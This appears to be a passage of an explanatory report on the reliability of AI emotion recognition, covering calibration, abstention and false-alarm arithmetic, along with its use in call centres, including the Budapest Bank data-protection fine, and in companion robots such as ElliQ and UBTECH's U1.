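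The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same everywhere, which is optimistic. On a complaints line, many callers who aren't angry are at least irritated, so the software would probably flag more of them as angry.

### Errors over a long conversation

Most systems label individual utterances, and a call contains many. If the software wrongly flags 10% of calm utterances, its errors are independent, and a caller speaks 20 times and stays calm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A call centre that reacted to a single flag would therefore react to most calm callers.

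Requiring five flagged utterances out of 20 cuts the chance of wrongly flagging a calm caller to 4%, but it also misses many callers who are angry only briefly. If the software detects 80% of angry utterances, a caller who is angry in four of the 20 would reach five flags 57% of the time.

Errors are seldom independent, however. If software flags every utterance from one calm caller in ten, perhaps because they speak loudly, and none from the others, its false-alarm rate per utterance is still 10%, but no rule for combining utterances would prevent false alarms for the loud callers. Averaging reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as the face models' tendency to label older people's neutral faces sad or angry. Systems that use earlier turns can also carry a mistake forward.

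### Calibration

A company could set its own rule for acting on predictions if it knew how likely each one was to be right. Most systems output a probability, but it is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct (Chou, Goncalves and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Calibration*). An overconfident system is right less often than its confidence implies.

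The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
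|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 600 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 50–60% | 400 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

ECE = 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points

A low ECE doesn't make a system useful. A program that labeled every line in MELD's test set "neutral" with 48.1% confidence would have an ECE of zero, because 48.1% of the lines are neutral, but it would never detect an emotion.

UEmo-D1, the small model that led the accuracy comparison of November 2026, also had the best calibration. Wu and colleagues compared it with eight other open models, including these four:

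| Model | ECE, conversation tests | ECE, all six groups of tests | Accuracy, conversation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEmo-D1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.4 | 19.9 | 70.3% |
| OneEmo | 13.0 | 13.2 | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 21.3 | 29.6 | 71.7% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 32.7 | 17.8 | 21.7% |

Qwen3-Omni was slightly more accurate on conversations than Qwen2.5-Omni but had a much larger calibration error, so a buyer can't judge a model's calibration by its accuracy. The comparison includes no closed commercial models.

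UEmo-D1's calibration came mostly from its training. The team did adjust the probabilities afterwards by temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number, T, before the softmax step:

probability of an emotion = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all emotions

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 67% at T = 1 and 51% at T = 2. The order of the emotions doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. For UEmo-D1, a T of 1.079 lowered expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 5.0 to 4.7. Further training raised ECE by much more than scaling lowered it. One extra pass through the data raised it to 10.5 and a second raised it to 14.2, with a small loss of accuracy. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning nearly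 doubled ECE, to 9.3, but raised accuracy by 0.1 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have counted it as an improvement.

These results apply to data like the training data. The team chose T on clips from the same collections as the test, and UEmo-D1 was still overconfident on art photographs and abstract images, which its training data lacked. A change in base rates can also make a model poorly calibrated. When a fifth of calls are angry, about 67% of the alarms from the detector in the first example are correct. If it reports 67% confidence for those alarms, it will still report 67% in a call centre where 5% of calls are angry, but only 30% of its alarms will be correct. A company that knows both base rates can correct the figure with the odds formula, but before installing the software, few will know how many of their callers are angry.

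General-purpose models can also state a confidence in words. *EmoCaliber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on images that evoke emotion in viewers. GPT-5's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 28.2 when it chose among seven to 25 emotions and 3.4 when it chose only between positive and negative. The test involved no conversations, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but the difference suggests that calibration should be checked separately for each list of labels.

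Specialised conversation systems have the same weakness. In *Is multimodal conversational emotion recognition satisfactory?* (July 2026), Tu, Jing and colleagues identify three obstacles: overconfident predictions, the lack of a standard way to evaluate systems, and datasets whose fixed speakers and topics make it harder to generalise to new scenarios. After retesting existing models, some of them on unseen scenarios, they describe calibration as crucial to reliability and fairness. Some of the drop in performance with new speakers may be avoidable, because *Generalizing to Unseen Speakers* (2025) reports that adding random variation to speaker information during training substantially improved several models on two datasets.

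### Evidence and conflict

Softmax probabilities have a deeper limitation. With four emotions, an output of 25% each could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence at all, for example because the microphone failed. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, a study from October, keep the two cases apart. Each modality produces an amount of evidence for each of K emotions, which the system converts as follows:

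belief in an emotion = evidence for it / (total evidence + K)

uncertainty = K / (total evidence + K)

If the voice gives six units of evidence for anger and none for the other three emotions, belief in anger is 6/10 and uncertainty is 4/10. A silent recording gives no evidence, so its uncertainty is 1. The system then combines two modalities, such as voice (v) and words (w), emotion by emotion:

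fused belief = (belief v × belief w + belief v × uncertainty w + belief w × uncertainty v) / (1 − conflict)

Conflict is calculated by multiplying each belief from one modality by each belief the other modality places in a different emotion, then adding the products. If the beliefs from the voice are 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral, and those from the words are the reverse, conflict is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the fused result is 50% for each emotion. A modality with no evidence produces no conflict and leaves the other one's beliefs unchanged.

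On the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, using sound and text, the evidential system was 84.3% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.2 points. A softmax system that joined the vectors was 76.4% accurate, with an ECE of 15.3 points. Five separately trained models combined were as well calibrated as the evidential system but needed five times the computing. All of these systems would probably do worse on real calls.

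### Giving no answer

If a system's confidence scores roughly indicate when it is likely to be wrong, it can abstain, giving no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it does answer. Raising the threshold usually improves accuracy on those cases but lowers coverage.

Usama and Jung tested how well different signals pick out errors when a person can review only 20% of the utterances. The last column follows from the system's overall accuracy of 84.3%.

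| How the 20% is chosen | Errors it contains | Accuracy on the other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 84% |
| Most evenly spread probabilities | 58% | 92% |
| Most conflict between modalities | 80% | 96% |
| A separate network trained to predict errors | 81% | 96% |

In a batch of 1,000 utterances, the system would mislabel about 157, and the 200 utterances with the most conflict would include about 126 of those errors (80%). A reviewer checking those 200 would find a wrong label in nearly two out of three. This is partly due to a training step that pushed the system to show conflict when it was wrong. Without that step, selecting utterances by conflict still caught 71% of the errors.

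The study includes a harder test, in which a system trained on IEMOCAP's English dialogues labelled Korean conversations. It was 62.3% accurate overall, and over 90% accurate after rejecting the half of the cases in which it was least confident. But about 71% of the Korean utterances are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate than the system was without rejecting any cases, and the half it kept may have been mostly neutral. The system was right on fewer than 35% of the cases it rejected. If those contain most of the anger and sadness, rejecting them raised accuracy by leaving out the emotions the system was meant to recognize.

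Abstaining when signals conflict also fails if every signal points to the same wrong emotion. Usama and Jung describe a clip that could be laughing or crying, where voice and words both pointed to the wrong emotion, so the conflict was low.

*A Trustworthy Method for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the confidence threshold using versions of precision and recall that take confidence into account, then reporting accuracy and F1 on the same basis. These scores are easy to misread without the coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, because a system that answers only the easiest tenth of cases can score very well.

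A system can return several labels instead of none when it is unsure. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to find a cut-off that, say, 90% of the correct labels pass. For a new utterance, the system returns every emotion that passes, so a clear case might give "anger" and an unclear one "anger or sadness". *Coverage-guaranteed speech emotion recognition via calibrated uncertainty-adaptive prediction sets* proposes a related method for detecting road rage in drivers' voices.

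The 90% guarantee holds on average if new speakers resemble those in the labelled examples, but coverage for a single emotion can be far below 90%. Fear accounts for 1.9% of MELD's test lines, so a system could leave "fear" out of every set it returned and still meet a 90% target. *Reliable uncertainty estimation in emotion recognition in conversation using conformal prediction framework* reports that the basic method covers emotions unevenly because of biases in the underlying models, and it presents a variant that greatly reduces the imbalance.

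### The case for using imperfect systems

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are wrong. Suppose a supervisor has time to listen to 200 of the 10,000 calls in the first example. A random 200 would include about ten angry calls. A random 200 of the software's alarms would include about 59, because 29.6% of alarms are right. The supervisor then catches many of the false alarms before anybody acts on them.

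People also err, so perfection is the wrong standard. Listeners were right only about two-thirds of the time, both on the acted Italian clips and when judging mild frustration. But fifty agents misjudge callers in different ways, while a single program makes the same mistake with every caller who has a particular accent or manner of speaking. Agents can also ask the caller when they are unsure.

Trends are a better use of weak predictions than individual cases. The software in the example flags 13.5% of calls when 5% are angry. If it flags 17% the next month, the company can work back to the share of angry calls:

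share of angry calls = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

(17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 10%

Anger has doubled, and with 10,000 calls, chance alone moves such an estimate by only about one percentage point either way. The method depends on the detection rate and the false-alarm rate staying constant. If a software update raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12% while anger stayed at 5%, the formula would give 7.7%. Comparing two branches could also be misleading if their customers have different accents, because the rates could differ between them.

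For individual decisions, the case depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that a response would have prevented. Responding is worthwhile when

probability that the person is angry > F / (F + M)

The costs below are invented, to show how much the threshold moves.

| Response | F | M | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
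| Ask the caller whether everything is all right | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Transfer the call to a senior agent | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Record the caller as hostile | 40 | 10 | 80% |

When 5% of calls are angry, an alarm is right 30% of the time, which justifies asking the question but not transferring the call. When 20% are angry, it is right 67% of the time, which justifies both. Neither call centre should put an alarm on anyone's record, because a note on file may affect the caller for years. Errors matter less when the response is minor and can be undone in the next sentence.

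Even if each transfer takes only five minutes of a senior agent's time, the 950 false alarms add up to 79 hours and the 400 true ones to 33. The harm can also be small on average but large for some callers, if the same people trigger a false alarm every time they call. A company therefore has to measure error rates on its own callers, and separately for different groups of them.

The harm from a miss depends on what the software replaces. If agents keep listening as carefully as before, the callers on the 100 missed calls are no worse off than without it. If the company has told its agents to rely on the alarm, or has cut supervisors because of it, those callers may lose the attention of somebody who would have noticed. The argument for an imperfect detector is therefore much stronger when it adds to human attention than when it replaces it, especially where a miss could leave a person in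 danger.

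## What do recognition errors do in customer service?

A recognition error can send a calm customer to a complaints specialist, leave an angry one talking to a machine, or lower the rating of an agent who did nothing wrong. The harm depends largely on whether a person checks the software's output before the company acts on it. Researchers have measured the errors far more closely than their effects on customers and staff.

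### How call centres use it

Some products advise agents during calls. Cogito listens to the conversation and shows the agent prompts when it detects emotion, according to Insight7, a competitor that says Cogito is used in call centres with more than 500 agents. An older article in The Outline reported that Cogito displayed a heart when a customer was emotional, whether pleased or furious. The article also described CallMiner, a rival product, which displayed photographs of cute animals when the customer seemed satisfied, and soothing talking points with a reminder to "calm down" when the customer seemed annoyed. Because Cogito used the same symbol for anger and delight, it couldn't mistake one for the other, but the agent had to work out which the customer felt.

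The outsourcing company DATAMARK describes a similar use in *When Customer Emotions Cost Millions*. Its client, a large American fuel company, had found negative sentiment after one in three escalated calls, and wanted emotion detection to help agents change their approach before a call escalated.

Other products score calls, often all of them. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a study of workplace surveillance, describes software that labels conversations positive or negative and is said to rate workers' "friendliness" and "empathy" by their tone of voice. One vendor promises to "implement empathy at scale".

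Voice agents hold the conversation themselves, so the software can act without anybody's approval. Haptik's *Real-Time Sentiment Analysis in Voice AI* describes an agent that transfers the caller to a person when a "frustration index" passes a threshold. Cyfuture AI says in *Voice Emotion Detection* that its CyBot detects frustration, anxiety and satisfaction during the call and adapts immediately. It also advertises support for more than 70 languages, a bold claim because some audio models do much worse in one language than in another. Vonage offers live alerts for negative sentiment and tells buyers in *Sentiment analysis solutions* that accuracy is critical.

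Published accuracy figures are rare. TurboCall, which sells voice agents, claims 75% to 85% "in controlled environments". Recognisers usually do worse outside such environments, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well they detect an emotion as rare as anger.

Some vendors acknowledge the limits. CallSphere's *Emotion-Aware Voice Agents* calls the usual list of seven basic emotions "unreliable on phone audio" and recommends five broader states, such as frustrated, confused and satisfied. Fini's *Emotion detection* warns that an accuracy percentage on a datasheet describes one test set, and that no standards body sets a pass mark. It advises buyers to have several people label real conversations, then check precision and recall for each emotion and each accent.

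### Written service chats: EmoWOZ-CS

Companies rarely release their service conversations, so researchers at Ghent University staged some. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* describes the resulting dataset, EmoWOZ-CS, which contains 2,148 written dialogues in Dutch. Each of 179 people played the customer in 12 chats about flights, online shopping, travel bookings or telecoms. The customers were supposed to believe they were writing to a chatbot, but student workers wrote the replies. The researchers told these workers to steer each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending, in roughly equal numbers.

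Outside labellers then assigned one or more emotions to every customer message and scored its valence, arousal and dominance. Three of them labelled the same 838 messages to measure agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for emotions, 0.58 for valence, 0.50 for arousal and 0.31 for dominance. The customers also went back over their first chat and labelled their own emotions, which allows a direct comparison between perceived and felt emotion.

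The table shows five of the emotions. Overlap is the number of messages that both the customer and an outside labeller marked with the emotion, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The last column gives the score of a Dutch language model that the team trained to label each customer turn from its words.

| Emotion | Share of customer messages | Kappa between labellers | Overlap with customer's own label | F1 of trained model |
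|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49.4% | 0.65 | 41% | 86% |
| Gratitude | 14.5% | 0.96 | 28% | 90% |
| Annoyance | 7.6% | 0.32 | 15% | 11% |
| Anger | 7.2% | 0.55 | 23% | 38% |
| Joy | 3.6% | 0.46 | 13% | 48% |

Agreement between customers and outside labellers was only 0.21 over all emotions, about a third of the labellers' agreement with each other. For example, labellers agreed almost perfectly on gratitude, probably because people write "thank you", but in more than half of the cases the customer had not reported feeling grateful. A company that counted detected gratitude as satisfaction would therefore partly be counting politeness. With fear, only the customer reported the emotion in over 70% of cases, so a worried customer may write nothing that a person or a program could recognise as worry.

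The model was right on 74.4% of turns, versus about 50% for always answering "neutral", but its macro F1, which weights every label equally, was 42.6%. If its precision and recall for anger are equal, about six in ten of its anger flags are wrong and it misses about six in ten angry turns. It was much worse at annoyance and never correctly identified fear. Part of this error must come from the labels, because people also disagreed about annoyance. The team used fairly small models, so a large language model might do better.

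A system that warns agents before a conversation escalates has to predict the customer's emotion before the customer writes, which is harder than recognizing it afterward. The researchers tested this using the operator's last message and the customer's previous one as input. Accuracy fell to 53–55% and macro F1 to 16–18%. The best version was only about five points more accurate than always predicting "neutral". Almost all the useful information came from the operator's message, so the model mostly learned to associate unhelpful replies with upset customers.

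GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, made these predictions without training for the task and was right on 16% of turns in Dutch and 21% in a translated English version. It predicted negative emotions far too often. This made it somewhat better than the trained model at predicting anger (F1 of 24% against 16% in Dutch), but an agent who relied on it would get frequent false warnings about customers who were about to write something calm.

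The participants role-played their complaints. Over 83% were aged 18 to 26 and three-quarters were women, because the student workers recruited people they knew. About a quarter strongly suspected or knew that a human was answering. Real customers have money at stake and may express themselves differently, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

### Frustration on calls with a clinical voice agent

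The November 2026 study *Does the Voice Matter?* used recordings of real calls in which a voice agent telephoned eye patients for routine follow-up. Most of the researchers work for the British company Ufonia. They selected calls likely to contain frustration from a set of over 2,000, using low satisfaction ratings and patients' remarks that they didn't want to speak to a machine.

Three annotators, who could listen to the surrounding conversation, labelled every patient turn in six calls as frustrated, not frustrated or inconclusive. All three agreed on 78.5% of turns, and pairwise kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, which is high for this field. The team drew a balanced set of 75 frustrated and 75 other turns from these calls, then added 24 calls labelled by one annotator. Those 24 calls had 564 usable turns, of which 65 (11.5%) were frustrated.

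The score is balanced accuracy, another name for unweighted accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

The same annotators also checked 150 turns of acted speech from IEMOCAP, chosen to have roughly the same mix of lengths as the clinical turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, scored 79.4% on the acted audio and 71.3% on the clinical audio. From transcripts, it scored 74.8% on the acted turns and 66.7% on the clinical ones. Across the three models tested on both sets, scores were 8.1 points lower on the clinical calls (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.6). Turn length therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between acted and real speech, though the interval is wide enough that the rest could be small. One-word turns were about equally hard in both sets.

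The main question was whether sound helps beyond the transcript. The team prompted each model in two ways. The first told it to attend to the delivery when it received sound and to the wording when it received text. The second used the same instruction for both inputs and asked only for the patient's state. The table gives balanced accuracy on the six calls.

| Model | Sound, told to attend to delivery | Transcript, told to attend to wording | Sound, identical instruction | Transcript, identical instruction |
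|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.0% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 65.3% | 56.7% | 68.7% |
| Voxtral Mini | 52.7% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Sound helped only the two Gemini 2.5 models, and only when the instruction told them to listen for delivery. Their average gain over all 30 calls was 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 7.5, so there may be no real gain. The two small open models did worse with sound. When the instruction was the same for sound and transcript, no model's score differed reliably between the two over the 30 calls. A classifier that used only the number of words in the turn scored 57.3%, so much of these models' performance may come from little more than detecting long turns.

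Adding six earlier patient turns as context raised the transcript's score by about two points, but it was still lower than the score for sound without context. Training on clinical calls gave the best overall score on the 30 calls, 71.6%, but the trained classifier detected none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the added calls.

The consequences of errors are clearer when the software decides which turns nobody needs to check. The researchers counted a turn as confidently cleared when both Gemini 2.5 models answered "not frustrated" three times out of three. The table shows what this rule would do on the 24 added calls, using the instructions that favour each input.

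| | Transcript | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Turns cleared | 491 | 288 |
| Frustrated turns among them | 42 (9%) | 15 (5%) |
| Turns left for a person to check | 73 | 276 |
| Frustrated turns among them | 23 (32%) | 50 (18%) |

A clinic using transcripts would have little to check but would miss 42 of the 65 frustrated turns, while a clinic using sound would miss 15 but would have to check half of everything patients said. The researchers conclude that neither method is ready to run alone. The screened calls contain more frustration than ordinary ones, so in ordinary calls a smaller share of the cleared turns would be frustrated.

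An update can also change the errors, even if the clinic changes nothing. Google plans to retire the two Gemini 2.5 models, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did 3.5 points worse with sound than with transcripts over the 30 calls. A company that had chosen sound because it worked would have to test again after switching.

### What happens to the customer

When a system misses a customer's emotion, it treats that customer like any other. This can be serious on a clinical call, because a frustrated patient may answer curtly or hang up before mentioning something a clinician needs to know. A voice agent that misses frustration also won't transfer the caller to a person, even though frustrated callers need one most.

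A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, but the harm depends on the queue. If a threshold like Haptik's sends a calm caller to a person, the caller may be delighted if somebody answers at once but annoyed after a ten-minute wait. Transfers also add up quickly if one flagged utterance is enough to trigger them. False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. A router that wrongly detected anger in African American Vernacular English, as the text models did, would treat polite speakers of the dialect as difficult customers.

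Software that changes its tone because it has wrongly detected an emotion can waste the customer's time. EmoWOZ-CS gives some idea of how customers react to different replies. After the operator expressed empathy, 61% of the emotion labels on the customer's next turn were neutral and 11% were gratitude. After an explanation, 35% were gratitude, and after an apology, 24% were gratitude and 7% were anger. After an inappropriate reply, 24% were anger. The operators chose their replies partly in response to the customer's mood, so these figures don't prove that explanations work better than sympathy. But they suggest that recognising anger correctly is of limited use to a voice agent that can only apologise, and that a customer with a billing question would rather get an answer than a mistaken "I can hear that you're upset".

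The Daily Upside's *Why Weaker Emotion AI Is Better* reports researcher Yifan Yu's argument that customers may act more upset than they are to get better treatment from a chatbot, which then gives refunds or support to the wrong people. More accurate recognition of how a customer sounds would not prevent this, because the customer does sound upset. It might even help people who act convincingly, which is the argument for keeping such systems weak. A company could avoid the problem by letting emotion affect the tone of a reply but never the size of a refund.

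### What happens to the agent

An agent can compare a live prompt with the customer's voice and ignore the prompt if it seems wrong. A score is harder to dispute because it arrives later and summarises calls the agent has half forgotten. Suppose software wrongly marks 10% of every agent's calls as unfriendly, and a call centre reviews 100 calls for each of its 150 agents. The average agent gets ten bad marks, but about six agents get 16 or more by chance alone. A manager who checks the lowest-ranked agents each month will find someone who did nothing different from the rest.

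With 1,000 calls for each agent, most of that bad luck evens out. But if the software misclassifies one agent's accent or naturally flat voice as cold, every additional call makes the low score look more reliable. If the score counts customers' anger, an agent on the complaints line would also look worse than one who takes new orders. *Recorded for Quality Assurance*, an essay in Real Life, adds that scoring vocal tone holds workers responsible for things they may not consciously control. An agent told to sound warmer may not know what to change, unlike one told to use a customer's name.

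Most studies of workers' reactions are small. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers, who regarded emotion recognition by employers as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers also concluded that it may enforce emotional labour, the work of showing the feelings a job demands. That risk does not depend on accuracy, since a system that always detected irritation correctly would leave agents even less room to hide it. Oder (2023), in a master's thesis based on interviews in an Austrian call centre, found that flawed tools increased agents' emotional labour. The thesis covers AI tools in general, but the finding plausibly applies to emotion recognition, because agents have to soothe customers the tool has annoyed. The EU now bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break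 EU Rules?*, writes that this could affect tools that score agents' tone or flag their stress.

The best field evidence in favour of emotion recognition in customer service comes from *Half human, half machine* (Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues, 2020), a study of 2,459 real interactions in financial-sector call centres. The software analysed the customer's speech and showed the agent one of seven emoticons, for six emotions and neutral, updated every three seconds. It gave no advice. Agents with the display were significantly more effective at regulating customers' emotions than agents without it, and this success improved how the agents themselves felt. The system also caused stress, which offset part of that improvement.

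The display probably helped despite frequent errors. Five minutes of customer speech produces 100 labels, so even a recogniser that was right 90% of the time would show ten wrong emoticons. But each one vanished after three seconds, and the agent could hear the customer. However, agents also used the display to judge whether they had calmed the customer, which weakens the evidence, because a smiling emoticon can make an agent feel successful even when it is wrong. Effects on customer loyalty or on how long agents stay in the job would be better evidence, but field studies of emotion recognition that measure them are hard to find.

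Automated scoring of every call can work well when it measures something simpler than emotion. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examined about 150 agents and 187,839 calls at a European financial company. Trainers there used to pick three calls per agent for each coaching session, and both trainers and agents complained that these were unrepresentative. In 2023 the company gave the trainers of two teams a tool that analysed the transcripts of all calls, and the study compared these teams with those that didn't yet have it.

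Handling time fell by about 60 seconds per call, or 9% to 10%. It fell by 17% for newer agents and 7% for experienced ones. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the rise was only marginally significant. The tool recorded topics, time on hold, and habits such as filler and hedging words. Trainers could check a count of filler words against the transcript, and they decided what to pass on to agents, who never received the scores directly. Checkable measures and review by trainers both limit the damage from errors. A company could copy them in a system that scores emotion, although a judgment such as "insufficient empathy" would be harder to check than a count of filler words.

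Other kinds of AI have had mixed effects on how agents feel. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study at a meal delivery company, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) found that AI improved the mood reported by agents who worked only in chat and worsened it for those who also worked in other channels. A tool that helps with one task may leave some agents with more of the unpleasant tasks.

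Employers may be able to protect agents from stress without reading their emotions. Das Swain and Lee were part of a study that followed 18 agents in a South Korean city government call centre for a month and asked them to rate their stress after calls. According to NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, the length of the call, the type of enquiry and the notes the agent typed were among the strongest predictors of that stress. Companies already hold these records. Using them to schedule breaks is still monitoring, but it avoids guessing feelings from a voice, and the study checked its predictions against the agents' own reports.

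### The Budapest Bank case

Hungary's data protection authority examined one such system and ruled against it on 8 February 2022. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and software analysed the new recordings every night. It searched for keywords and estimated the customer's emotional state, then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the list to choose whom to call back. The authority describes this in its summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days. The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

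If the bank had used the software only in this way, the software's errors would have done little harm. A contented customer might have received an unnecessary call, or an angry one might not have been called. But the bank also used the results to rate its employees' work, as CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports, so a misread call could also count against the employee who took it.

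The bank told customers nothing specific about the analysis and gave them no way to object, so a customer whom the software had labelled angry couldn't know about the label or correct it. The bank's impact assessment had concluded that the processing posed a high risk to customers' rights, but the authority found that it offered no real measures to reduce that risk.

The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. As part of its reasoning, the authority stressed that the software predicted emotions poorly, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* (2022). Most of the breaches, however, concerned the legal basis, missing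 information and the lack of a right to object, and would have occurred even if the software had recognised emotions perfectly.

Law firms interpret the decision differently on what call centres may still do. CMS notes that the authority did not rule AI analysis of service calls unlawful in itself, but hinted that only informed consent, freely and actively given, could justify it. DLA Piper reads the decision more strictly on emotion analysis, which it understands the authority to accept only in rare situations where the benefit outweighs the possible harm, such as certain cases of patient treatment.

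## What do recognition errors do in companion robots?

A companion robot that misjudges its owner's mood may answer sadness with cheerful chatter, or apologise to someone who is only concentrating. Researchers have filmed such mistakes in small studies, and many users forgave them. There is little evidence on how often these mistakes happen in homes, because trials of companion robots have mostly measured loneliness and rarely checked what the robot detected.

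### The products and what they do with an emotion

Many of the first people to live with a companion robot are older Americans who own ElliQ, a tabletop device from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. A few thousand have gone to American homes since 2023, mostly through nonprofits and state health departments, according to ISPR's *To stay in her home at 85, she let in AI robot ElliQ* (2026). Much of what ElliQ does needs no emotion recognition. It asks one owner how he slept, tells him about the weather and suggests a workout (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Forget Gen Z*, 2026). But Intuition Robotics says ElliQ monitors subtle shifts in mood, sleep and activity and can alert clinicians, according to The Robot Report.

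Other makers advertise emotion recognition directly. The Fubao KZ100 is supposed to detect anxiety and calm the person by talking, according to *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), an article from the newspaper Economic Information Daily, which Xinhua carried in July. Guangxi, a region in southern China, bought 35 of the robots for welfare homes and community care centres. An'an, a robotic panda for older people and special-education students, goes beyond emotion recognition to "active understanding", its university developers claim in XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026). The Yonbo X1, a robot for children, adjusts its replies to facial expressions, tone of voice and keywords, according to the retailer Wellbots' page *Yonbo X1 AI Robot*.

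The most ambitious claims concern the U1, a life-sized humanoid that the Chinese company UBTECH launched on 30 June 2026. Prices start at 119,800 yuan, and UBTECH (2026) reported 13,361 orders by launch day. The top version costs 990,000 yuan, and only adults may buy or use any version, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026).

A robot can use a detected emotion to change its wording or tone, suggest an activity or notify a relative. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, show one way of doing the first. Their service robot brought people the materials for a bag of sweets, and on some deliveries it deliberately stopped too far away. The software then worked in two steps:

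1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received a short video of the person's reaction and described the emotion in one or two sentences.
2. A second instruction asked the model to adapt the standard apology, "Apologies for the delay; here are your items", to that description.

A participant with crossed arms and a slight frown received a sincere apology for "the significant delay". Another, who was laughing, heard "What a wonderful laugh!" before the apology. The video analysis took 6.8 seconds, fast enough for an apology on the robot's next trip but too slow for ordinary conversation.

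### The claim of 90% accuracy

UBTECH says the U1's language model recognises more than 20 fine-grained emotional states with over 90% accuracy. The Economic Information Daily article repeats the figure. Neither the announcement nor the article names a test, a dataset, the emotions or the people who chose the reference labels. A published test behind the figure is hard to find.

The accuracy UBTECH claims is far above comparable published results. The winner of the 2025 challenge on podcast speech was right 43% of the time with eight emotions, and CLEAR reached a weighted F1 of about 77% with six emotions and professional actors. People also find the task harder when there are more emotions to choose from. The raters with psychology degrees who judged 40 emotions in synthetic speech were barely consistent with each other, and UBTECH would have needed labellers who agreed on more than 20.

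A classifier can still score above 90% on an easy test. In the Italian collection of acted speech, one matched the label on 92% of the clips on which all five listeners agreed. Accuracy can also be high because most of the test clips are neutral. To interpret UBTECH's figure, a buyer would need the F1 for each emotion, measured on ordinary conversation with people who were not in the training data.

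The article that repeats the claim also quotes a more cautious view from Cong Dachao, who directs strategy for household robots at the appliance maker Haier. He names memory, reasoning and understanding of emotion as the main weaknesses of current companion robots. A week earlier, a reporter for the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) had found at the 2026 World AI Conference that noise in the venue and people's chance expressions affected how stably and accurately AI systems understood emotion. The reporter's article, *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), also calls the technology immature and short of well-labelled data. The finding about noise and expressions is one journalist's observation at a trade fair, with no error rate. Living rooms are usually quieter than exhibition halls but have other problems.

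### Why a home is difficult

Distance is one source of recognition errors in companion robots. A caller speaks into a telephone, but a robot on a shelf picks up its owner's voice from across the room, perhaps with the television on. The 2018 CHiME-5 speech recognition challenge used recordings of dinner parties in real homes. The organisers' best baseline got about half the words wrong from microphones that the speakers wore and about four-fifths wrong from microphones placed in the room. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but distance and overlapping voices still make speech harder to transcribe, which leaves less information for emotion recognition systems that rely mainly on words.

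A companion robot may also confuse speakers when several people talk near it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive that holds conversations using generative AI. The toy sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. A robot that makes this mistake could attribute a mother's irritation to her son.

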